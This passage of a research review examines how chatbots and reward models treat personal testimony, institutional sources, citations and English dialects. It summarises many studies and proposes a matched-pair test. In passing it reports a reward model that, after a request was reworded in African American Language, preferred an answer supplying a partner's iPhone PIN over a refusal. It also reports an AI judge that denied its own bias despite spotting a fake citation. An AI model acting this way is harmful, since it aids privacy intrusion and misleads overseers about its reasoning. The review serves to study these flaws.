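| Negative words | Usually under 5% either way | Up 24–38% |

The models also shifted the essays' meaning in much the same direction, towards a region where none of the students' essays lay, while the students' revisions went in many directions. In one essay, a student joked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*. Gemini replaced the reference to the film with "futuristic fiction".

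The edits labeled "minimal" cut pronouns by 31–56%, but the label is misleading because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which allows a model to rewrite the whole essay. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked only for grammar corrections and left out the expert's comments, the essays changed far less. On one measure of meaning, GPT-5 mini's grammar corrections moved an essay by 0.051, compared with 0.240 for the rewrite. Someone who wants to keep their own voice can therefore preserve much more of it by asking only for grammar corrections.

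The rise in emotional words doesn't fit a detached institutional voice. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models trained to please people in general may learn to use every kind of persuasion at once, much like clickbait. They didn't test this, and their study had no base model for comparison. The rise may also come from how they measured emotion, which was by counting words from a list that links vocabulary to emotions. Prose with more adjectives and fewer pronouns has more room for such words, so "A promising and responsible technology" could score higher than "I was scared the whole way home", although only the second describes a feeling.

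*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more words associated with anger in AI-written scientific text and more associated with trust in the human originals, whereas the models added words associated with trust to the student essays. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models polished or rephrased people's writing, the style became more uniform but the meaning survived. This doesn't necessarily contradict the student essay results, since polishing a text requires less change than revising it in response to an expert's criticism.

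Abdulhai and colleagues also examined 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, half of them apparently written entirely by AI. The AI-written reviews commented less on whether a paper was clear or relevant, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the other reviews, although the abstract gives the difference as one point. The conference prohibited AI-written reviews, so reviewers who submitted them anyway may differ from the rest in other ways.

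### Neutrality by policy and by accident

OpenAI's published default of objectivity could explain why a chatbot gives a balanced answer to someone who asks whether money leads to happiness. It wouldn't explain a balanced essay for someone who has already said that money doesn't, because the policy allows users to request a perspective. The 68.9% figure combines participants who pasted in the essay question and submitted the reply, and who may have had no view to lose, with those who stated an opinion and got a survey of both sides instead of the perspective they had asked for. Only the participants' conversations with the model could show how many there were of each.

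In one published conversation, a light user asked GPT-4o mini a one-sided question, "How does money lead to happiness?" The reply described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted", listed seven ways in which money can help and ended with caveats. The user included several of the arguments in an essay that began by saying money "can certainly lead to happiness". The balanced reply did no harm here because the user supplied the stance. Someone who let the model write the whole essay might have submitted an equally balanced one.

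In the revision study, models sometimes made an essay more partisan. One student had conceded that both sides made valid points before supporting self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini removed the concession and called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". Another student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues report a general drift towards supporting the technology, which a neutrality policy would not produce. This is advocacy in institutional prose, and readers may find it harder to notice than the organiser's call to knock on doors.

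### Asking for a side or a story

Users can also ask for advocacy directly, and the closest evidence on how models respond is *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 150 school essays, 100 of them persuasive, with GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts in the role of a student. The students used words of obligation such as "should", "must" and "have to" 52.9 times per 10,000 words, and GPT-4o used them 25.3 times. For "need to" alone, the rates were 7.7 and 0.3. The gap came mostly from a minority of students who used such words heavily, and the student's rate was higher in only 57% of the pairs of essays.

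GPT-4o may therefore argue a case while putting less pressure on the reader. But the students were about 13 to 16 years old, and an adult might also write fewer "shoulds". Writers can also advocate without these words, as the organiser does by giving the tenant a command, "Report him today". Hart and colleagues attribute the models' rates mainly to the formal writing in their training data, not to the raters, and point out that the rates are within the range for published books. They report no comparison with base models that could test this explanation.

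Models can also write in the first person on request. One text in Milička and colleagues' benchmark was a memoir about the meaning of hope. The human author continued to reflect on the word, while GPT-4.5 presented an invented experience as testimony, introducing a husband called Derek who had caught "the virus" and was sinking into the sofa with fatigue. This was a reasonable response because the prompt had said that the text didn't need to be true.

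First-person writing differs from advocacy in what the model needs from the user. A model can write a good leaflet for a rent strike from public facts and the user's stated aim. It can't write a tenant's account of three weeks without heating unless the tenant supplies the details, so a helpful assistant would ask what happened. Changing "I" to "residents" loses the tenant's testimony, and inventing a shivering grandmother falsifies it.

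Asking a model to write in a particular person's voice may not produce that voice. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of individual authors. When the researchers mapped the reviews by style, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. None of these experiments asked for openly partisan text, such as a campaign speech, and measured whether the model softened it.

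### A matched-pair test

The studies of finished models can't show whether preference tuning penalises testimony, and none of the reward-model studies described so far tested it directly. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users rewarded anecdotes, but the comments they voted on also differed in content. A direct test would give reward models pairs of answers with the same facts, such as:

> A tenant who reported a broken boiler had an inspection within a week. The landlord stopped speaking to the tenant, who left when the lease ended.

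> I reported a broken boiler and had an inspection within a week. My landlord stopped speaking to me, and I left when the lease ended.

The full experiment would need several hundred pairs on different subjects, matched for length, formatting, confidence and advice. For half the pairs, a writer should make a genuine first-person account impersonal. For the rest, a writer should turn an impersonal report into a first-person account, with the consent of the people it describes. If all the originals were in one style, the reward model might score that style higher only because it scores originals higher than rewrites. Pairs of impersonal paraphrases would show how much scores vary when the style stays the same.

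A test of whether a reward model penalises personal testimony needs a request that makes the first person legitimate. If a tenant asks for help writing a statement to the housing office, "I reported a broken boiler" is the tenant speaking. If the tenant asks for advice, the same sentence would be a lie by the chatbot, and the reward model should penalise it. It should not penalise advice that quotes a named former tenant. Testing all three cases would show whether the model penalises testimony itself or only chatbots that pretend to be people.

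Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an average score difference of 0.2 in favour of the impersonal version means a rater would choose it about 55% of the time. In the simplified model of optimisation with a β of 0.1, the same difference would raise its share from 50% to 88%. If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 2, then 400 pairs would give a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1, just enough to detect an average difference of 0.2.

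Human raters should judge the same pairs. If the reward model favoured the impersonal versions but the raters showed no preference, the model would have learned a shortcut the raters never intended. If both favoured the impersonal versions, researchers should then compare groups of raters and ask for their reasons. If the reward model scored the two versions alike, any missing "I" in the finished chatbot's prose would be more likely to come from the example answers or the standing instructions.

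## Whose word models believe, and when that is unfair

Chatbots often search the web or read documents before they answer, so they have to choose which sources to rely on as well as how to write. Suppose a housing authority states on its website that an inspector will visit within a week, and a former tenant posts that it took two months. The chatbot could report both claims. If it reports only one, the choice may depend on who made the claim, how it is worded, or how often it appears in the search results.

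### Government records and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between two sources that disagree. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting records by changing one detail at a time about 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities. In one pair, one record says Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 and the other says August 1987. Because the entities are fictional, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

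Each record was a plain table, so prose style couldn't affect the choice. The researchers labelled the tables with invented sources of four kinds: a government office (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a named individual or a social media user. The model then had to pick one of the two values. The measure of its preference for the source of table A was

preference = P(A, sources shown) − P(A, no sources shown)

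where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A. If showing the sources raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the preference is 10 points. The subtraction removes any liking for the value itself. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, though only nine did so when the researchers reworded the instruction. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, whereas earlier research found that people see men as more credible.

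When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%, although the records contained nothing that could settle the question. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The replies usually matched the models' behaviour but significantly contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons, so a chatbot's answer about whom it trusts is unreliable.

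Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a government record with a conflicting social media claim, then added support for the social media claim in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table naming two users | 6 points |

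Posting the same thing twice adds no evidence, but the second copy was enough to make the models favour the user over the government. Adding a second person made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. The tenants' organiser said that a landlord can lose one complaint in a drawer but not twelve. Models like these might give more weight to one complaint pasted twelve times than to one signed by twelve people.

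Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the repetition effect in a small Gemma model by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72% of its original preferences.

The study doesn't show that preference tuning causes the ranking, because all 13 models were instruction-tuned and the researchers didn't test any base models for comparison. The ranking could come from pretraining, since web text often presents official records as authoritative. Three of the 13 are OLMo 2 models, so other researchers could run the same test on versions from earlier stages of training.

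The study also provides little evidence about testimony. Nothing in the prompts suggests that the named individuals had ever met Sarah Kim, so the models were comparing institutions with strangers. A better test would include Sarah Kim or her mother stating Sarah's date of birth.

### References, relevance and fake citations

In an older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found no preference among models for evidence written in an institutional style. They gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one real web paragraph for each side. They counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph, then had another model edit the paragraphs and counted again.

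Adding scientific references or rewriting a paragraph in a more objective tone made little difference or made it less convincing. Relevance mattered much more. A paragraph did substantially better when it began with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question. On this evidence, the former tenant's account would be no less convincing for being personal, but the ferry story would do badly because it never mentions landlords. The models date from 2023. Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so the experiment tests the effect of a text's content, not of its publisher.

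Newer models can be very responsive to an explicit claim of authority, even though anyone can make one. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right.

The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a "domain expert" and to be "pretty sure", though Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both the source and the user. The comparison is slightly unfair to the user, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". But Kumar and Chopra also found that deference to sources and deference to users are partly separate inside the models. When they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with trusting a source from Qwen3.5, agreement with wrong sources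 fell by 70 percentage points, while agreement with wrong users fell by only 17. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave its deference to official-sounding text intact.

Authority also sways AI judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "authority bias" among their known faults and tests for it by adding book citations, web references and quotations from famous people. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%. The judge's written explanations never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would not have noticed the problem.

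Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had a fabricated citation and the right one had none. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned about authority bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% |

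Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, since the questions come from a benchmark built around common misconceptions. But the gain from the warning shows that the citations did mislead the judges, and that changing the prompt removes much of the effect. Confident wording was much less of a problem, as Claude still chose the right answer 99% of the time when it sounded hesitant and the wrong one sounded certain.

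Asking the judge to review its own verdict was less effective. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong, and a review corrected only 28 of them. Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still concluded that its verdict had not been biased.

Citations don't always make a claim more believable. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised the overall error rate. Error rates were highest when a true claim had a fabricated citation, which suggests that the citation sometimes made models doubt it. On false claims, fabricated citations made three models err more often and three less often.

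Khurana and colleagues also varied the journal's prestige and the regional origin of the author's surname, and neither made a noticeable difference. If models had trusted authors with European surnames more than those with Asian or African ones, it would have been easy to argue that they were unfair.

### Three arguments about who gets a hearing

The main philosophical account of this kind of unfairness is Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. One is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Fricker's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama won't believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite the evidence in his favour.

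Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when people lack the concepts to make sense of an experience because people like them had little say in forming society's shared concepts. Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated advances. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't properly explain why she had left, because the term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use.

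Fricker doesn't count undeserved doubt as an injustice when the hearer has made an honest mistake about the speaker's reliability. It is unclear whether a language model can be prejudiced in Fricker's sense, but a speaker loses much the same thing when a model believes them less than it should as when a prejudiced person does.

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders criticised the ideal of citizens settling their differences through calm, reasoned discussion of the common good. Sanders argued that such discussion favours people who already sound reasonable to others, and cited studies of American juries in which men and people of higher status tended to dominate. Sanders proposed testimony as an alternative, in which people would tell their own stories in their own words without first having to show that they spoke for everyone.

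Iris Marion Young, a political theorist, made a related argument in "Communication and the Other" (1996). Young held that the usual norms of debate reward speech that is dispassionate, general and formal, and wanted to make room for three other forms of communication:

- Greeting acknowledges the other people in the discussion before any argument begins.
- Rhetoric fits what a speaker has to say to a particular audience, with humour, emotion or figures of speech.
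- Storytelling conveys an experience to people who haven't had it.

Young illustrates storytelling with a university deciding what to provide for wheelchair users, who can best explain their needs by describing the obstacles they meet. In Young's terms, the organiser's answer to the tenant is rhetoric and the former tenant's is storytelling. Institutional style is close to the norm Young criticised, and a chatbot that removes first-person arguments from people's essays applies that norm on their behalf.

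Fricker's testimonial injustice concerns whether others believe a speaker, but Sanders and Young are at least as concerned with whether a speaker gets to take part at all. When a council uses a chatbot to summarise 500 responses to a housing consultation, and the summary keeps the statistics but drops the stories, it leaves people out even if the chatbot didn't treat any of them as unreliable.

### A drug trial and a hospital ward

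The strongest reply to these arguments is that institutions are often more reliable sources than individuals. A civil registry records births soon after they happen and has procedures for correcting mistakes, while a stranger on social media may be guessing. One person's experience is also weak evidence about a population.

A chatbot can fairly give a large drug trial more weight than one patient's account. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 60% of the first group improve compared with 50% of the second. The ten-point difference is about 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Now a patient says, "I took it for two months and it did nothing." If the drug works as well as the trial suggests, 40% of patients could truthfully say that, and if it does nothing, 50% could. Someone who had seen no trial and thought the two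 possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate that the drug works from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Someone who had read the trial should hardly change their estimate. Disappointed patients may also be more likely to post, which would make the account even weaker evidence.

This reply fails when the question is what happened to a particular person, or whether an institution has behaved badly. Suppose a patient says that nurses left her without pain relief for six hours, and the hospital states that her care met its standards. For the sake of the calculation, suppose that 5% of patients on the ward suffer such neglect, that 30% of them complain, and that 1% of the other patients make the same complaint by mistake or in bad faith. The probability that her complaint is true is

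(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 61%

If the hospital denies 80% of true complaints and 95% of false ones, its denial lowers the probability that the complaint is true only to 57%. The denial is weak evidence because the hospital would probably have issued it either way. The patient was there, and the records that might contradict her come from the staff she is accusing.

Other evidence is better than her word on some questions about those six hours. A pharmacist may know better than she does whether another dose would have been dangerous. Her account alone can't show how common such neglect is, but many independent complaints could. Robert Francis's public inquiry into neglect at Stafford Hospital in England concluded in 2013 that the hospital trust's board had not listened enough to patients and staff.

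Both cases depend on how likely each source is to be right about the particular question. A preference for a source or a style is therefore defensible when it tracks reliability on that question, and unfair when it persists even though the sources are equally reliable. This fits Fricker's view that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. It also means that no fixed ranking of sources can be right for every question, which Schuster and colleagues accept. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that institutions can be captured by outside interests and that marginalised people can be more credible on matters such as race and gender.

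The test has two gaps. It doesn't cover the council's summary, where a story can deserve a place whether or not it is the most reliable evidence. It also requires measuring reliability, usually with records that institutions keep. If a hospital's complaint form has no category for what happened to a patient, the hospital's statistics will include no such cases, and her account will look like an outlier. A workplace survey in Carmita Wood's time could have had the same problem.

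### Applying the test to the experiments

Schuster and colleagues' ranking doesn't fail this test. A registry is more likely than a random account to have someone's date of birth right, so the sources were not equally reliable, and some preference for the registry is justified.

The size of the preference matters too. If two sources disagree, exactly one is right and they make mistakes independently, the probability that the first is right is

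r₁(1 − r₂) / [r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the time that each is usually right. If the registry is right 95% of the time and the social media user 60%, the registry should win with a probability of 93%, which is 43 points above an even split. Even if the user is right 90% of the time, the registry should gain 18 points. Before its extra training, the small Gemma model gave the government an advantage over social media users of only 3.4 points. By this standard, it trusted official records too little.

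Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, describe models' tendency to follow experts more than novices as a bias, but much of the behavior they found is also defensible. They gave 11 models exam questions with a one-line endorsement of an answer by someone whose level of expertise was stated. Without an endorsement, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points when the physician was right and lowered it by 36 when the physician was wrong. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered it by only 2 points.

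With those figures, deferring to the physician improves the model's accuracy as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. A physician who was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to about 85%. Deferring works well overall, even though accuracy drops after bad advice. That drop becomes a serious problem when someone can pose as a physician, because the model cannot check whether they are one.

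The evidence on whether models trust named publications fairly is mixed. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models choose between items with the same content but different sources. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics and 19% of the time on computer vision, which is reasonable because the journal's expertise is in medicine. But GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name and 53% of the time under its handle on X. The organisation is equally reliable under both names, although a handle is easier to imitate.

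Khan and colleagues also found that two models built from the same Llama base had markedly different source preferences, so later training can change these preferences. One model was trained on another model's written reasoning, so the difference may come from supervised fine-tuning.

The clearest evidence that preference tuning can produce an unfair preference comes from an experiment on shopping choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three models on 5,000 choices between products from two invented shops. The rewarded choice was always the better product, and one shop supplied it 80% of the time. Given equally good products from both shops, the models chose each shop about half the time before training. After training, they chose the shop that had usually supplied the better product 70–75% of the time. When each shop supplied the better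 product equally often in training, the models showed no preference.

Every judgement in the training data was fair, but the resulting preference persisted when the products were equal. If answers that quote official sources are usually more accurate, raters who care only about accuracy could similarly teach a chatbot to favour institutions over equally reliable witnesses. Nobody has shown that this happens with testimony. If it does, balanced examples might correct it, as they did for the models' existing preference for Amazon. Models chose Amazon over an equally good rival 54–63% of the time before the balanced training and 50–52% afterwards.

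Reputation should also matter less once the relevant facts are available. Song and colleagues found that models sometimes assumed a favoured shop was cheap when a listing gave no price. When they added the same price to both listings, Tülu 3 chose the favoured shop 59% of the time, down from 88%. Qwen3.5 still chose it 94% of the time, down from 96%.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) comes closest to testing models with reliability held equal. In an invented village, two people forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and all six models used this record when judging new forecasts. The forecasters then endorsed explanations of local events, blaming a summer fever, for example, on the goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. In some versions the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a marked post in the water, and in others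 to a river spirit.

Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credit for natural explanations but almost none for spiritual ones. They also trusted the forecaster's natural explanations less after the mention of the river spirit, although the record was still 18 out of 20. This discount may be fair when the question is what causes fevers, because the record shows skill at predicting the river, and a person who attributes that skill to a spirit may be a poor judge of causes. It would be much harder to defend if the question were next week's river level, because the record is direct evidence of skill at predicting that.

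Models don't always favour scientists, either. Guan had them rate vague New Age statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier 24-country study had found the physicist more credible. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, but generally switched to the physicist when Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary. All the statements were deliberately meaningless, so neither speaker deserved more credit, and both the people and the models were wrong to favour one.

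None of these experiments has a witness and an institution disagree about something the witness saw. Guan's village would be easy to adapt for this. A patient and a hospital could have equally good track records of reporting what happens on a ward, and then disagree about whether a nurse came.

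## How reward models and chatbots treat English dialects

A chatbot may also discount what people say because of their grammar. Suppose the tenant without heating writes in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. In AAL, "the heat off" means the heating is off now, while "the heat be off" means it goes off regularly. A chatbot that reads both as mistakes for "the heat is off" loses a difference that a housing officer would want to know about.

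Dialect is separate from the styles compared so far, since a person can testify, campaign, tell a story or write an encyclopedia entry in any dialect. Researchers usually compare AAL with what many call Standard American English. The main study of dialect in reward models uses the term White Mainstream English (WME) instead, since people see this variety as neutral in large part because of who speaks it.

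### Seventeen reward models and a rule-based translator

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions and converted the remaining 1,843 items into African American Language (AAL) with two sets of rules. One changes the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the other respells words to reflect pronunciation.

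The first experiment tested whether the models could still pick the better answer. All 17 were less accurate in AAL, by an average of 4 percentage points (from about 78% to 74%), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the new errors were serious. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was reworded as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model switched from preferring a refusal to preferring an answer that supplied a number.

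This experiment translated both the requests and the answers, so it can't show which translation caused the problem. Translating only the requests would have better tested whether reward models serve AAL speakers worse, because in ordinary use a chatbot would get a request in AAL and choose among answers in WME. The experiment also relies on the better answer still being better after translation, which Mire and colleagues checked on only a limited number of examples.

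The second experiment tested whether a reward model scores the same text lower when it is in AAL. Mire and colleagues added 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in AAL with a WME version that someone wrote later. The table gives effect sizes, which compare the average difference in score with how much scores vary. A positive number means WME scored higher. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

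| Texts | Original dialect | Effect sizes across the 17 models | Models that leaned towards WME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers, translated by rules | WME | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 |
| Tweets and other texts, translated by people | AAL | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 |

Eleven of the 17 models favored AAL on the human-written texts, nine of them significantly, and the average effect was close to zero. The paper's headline claim that reward models "frequently disprefer" AAL therefore rests mainly on the rule-generated texts.

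Those texts poorly represent how people write. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning in social media posts, but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer invites the user to "uploat" their blood test results. A reward model that gives this answer a lower score may be penalising what looks like a typo, and an AAL speaker might also mark it down.

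The human-written pairs came with no request, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt blank. The meaning of a score is unclear without a prompt, and a tweet is an odd thing to score as a chatbot's answer.

The two sets were also translated in opposite directions, from WME to AAL in the benchmark and from AAL to WME in the tweets. Reward models that simply prefer originals to translations would favour WME in the benchmark and AAL in the tweets, which is roughly what happened. Ruling this out would require originals in both dialects, just as the matched-pair test proposed for testimony requires originals on both sides. Mire and colleagues call for pairs written by AAL speakers, with requests included.

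The correlation between how strongly a text resembles AAL and how it scores was also mixed on the human-written texts, negative for nine models and positive for eight.

Newer evidence also suggests that a reward model may have no general preference for or against AAL that a single number could capture. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models scored words found only in AAL higher than words found only in the standard variety when each word stood alone. When the models scored whole passages of reasoning, they often scored AAL lower, by an amount that depended on the task and the model.

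### Answering AAL in AAL

In their third experiment, Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage a chatbot to reply in the user's dialect. They gave each model a request in AAL with the same answer written in both AAL and WME, then repeated this with a request in WME.

All 17 models preferred the WME answer whether the request was in WME or AAL, with average effects of 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. This test used the same rule-based translations, so the preference itself is open to the same objections. The comparison between the two figures is more informative, because the answers were identical and only the request changed. If the models had learned to prefer replies in the user's dialect, the AAL request should have reversed the preference or at least weakened it a lot, but it made almost no difference.

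Mire and colleagues describe this as steering the conversation towards WME and count it as a harm. Whether it is harmful depends on whether AAL speakers want a chatbot to answer them in AAL.

### Which stage of training widens the gap

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) provides the best test of whether preference tuning causes worse performance on some dialects. The researchers used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian pairs playing a guessing game in English, in which one player describes a secret word without using forbidden words. A language model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the secret word.

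The base models guessed correctly only about 5% of the time (Llama 2) or 8% of the time (Mistral), and the gap between the dialects was about one percentage point. After training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows how many points two versions of Mistral gained from SFT alone.

| Version | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT, later tuned into Zephyr | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
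| OpenChat, later tuned into Starling | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Scores improved for every dialect, but most for US English. Preference tuning then added little. It raised Zephyr's score on US English by a statistically significant amount, but its effects on Starling were too small to distinguish from chance.

On this evidence, SFT caused most of the gap, not preference tuning. But the base models could hardly have shown a gap, because a model that gets only 8% right for Americans can't score 17 points lower for Indians. Pretraining may already have left the models worse at understanding Indian and Nigerian English, with the difference becoming visible only after SFT taught them to play the game. The three groups also played separate games, so some groups' transcripts may have contained better hints.

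The study provides little evidence about human raters either. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for Zephyr, Starling and Tülu 2, the three models with published training stages. People rated answers for Llama 2 Chat, but Meta never released its SFT version.

Yang's results suggest the problem starts before SFT. In nine base models, Yang compared the adjustments each model would make in response to the same problem in AAL and in standard English. These differed more than the adjustments for two unrelated problems in standard English. Part of the difference comes from the method, which counts every word the model has to predict, including those that differ between the dialects. Still, the result fits with how little AAL there is in pretraining data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts AAL at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and attributes this to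 filters that remove it disproportionately.

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. It cuts AAL tweets into about 0.07 more pieces per word than their standard versions. When Yang made nine tuned models read letter by letter instead, the accuracy gap between the dialects narrowed in four and widened in five. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from what the models have learned. Yang also found that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, still reasoned less accurately about questions in AAL.

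### A bias that stayed in the reward model

Ryan and colleagues also tested which countries' opinions models share, and training had a clearer effect here. Using 245 questions from international surveys that people in seven countries had answered, they measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. Llama 2's base version was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but its chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The model's tilt toward American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. The other models shifted similarly, while their relative closeness to the United States and countries such as Germany or Australia hardly changed.

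Reward models seem a likely cause of this, and Ryan and colleagues' results for one of them appeared to support that explanation. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the Starling reward model score 181 countries as answers. For the 21 countries that also appear in Gallup polls, its ranking closely matched Americans' own (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll).

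But the chatbot trained with this reward model did not pick up the ranking. It ranked the countries much as other models built on Mistral did, including the base version. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model doesn't shape preferences on subjects that never come up in tuning.

The same may be true of AAL. Chatbots rarely write in AAL unprompted, so even if reward models penalise it, few candidate answers may be affected. The drop in accuracy is more worrying because it could affect tuning whenever a request is in AAL, but such requests are also scarce in preference data.

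Ryan and colleagues' results for other languages suggest that adding a modest number of requests in AAL, Indian English and Nigerian English to the training data might help chatbots handle those dialects. Tülu 2 was meant to be an English chatbot, but 13.1% of its SFT data was in other languages, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Ryan and colleagues did not try this with dialects.

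### Judging the speaker

A model can understand a dialect and still describe its speakers less favorably. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test, which linguists use to study people's attitudes by having them hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in AAL or standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The models associated AAL with more negative traits, and the dialect also affected their hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions.

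Training with human feedback made the models more positive about African Americans when the prompt named them, but it had no clear effect on what the models associated with the dialect. This contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the study trained this way. This is good evidence that preference tuning failed to remove the prejudice, but not that tuning caused it.

Later research found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 AAL tweets and their standard English versions from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models were given one tweet at a time, they rated the AAL versions worse on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The differences usually grew when the models were given both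 versions together, and the average effect for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent in some other versions of Llama.

Raters also compare texts side by side, so a rater who would barely notice dialect in a single answer might still let it decide between two. This is a guess, because the models in Kondapally and colleagues' study rated people's tweets, not chatbot answers. Some of the traits are also hard to separate from the text itself. The person who rewrote a tweet in standard English may have made it more formal too, so rating the result as more "sophisticated" is not obviously prejudice, though rating its writer as more intelligent is harder to defend.

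Kondapally and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a small Llama model to give an AAL tweet the same score it had given the standard version. This helped with some traits and made others worse. They list intelligence among the improvements in their introduction, but in their results section they report that the average gap in intelligence grew.

German dialects are not associated with race, but the models treat them much the same way. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) pairs 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. Ten models had to match two writers to jobs, houses or workshops based only on how each wrote. A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype, and 0 means it showed no pattern.

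GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job needing less schooling about 95% of the time. The design exaggerates this somewhat, because the model had to give each writer a different job and had no other information about them, whereas a real employer would also have a CV. But both texts were versions of the same Wikipedia article, so the dialect writer was disadvantaged despite using the same encyclopedic, institutional style.

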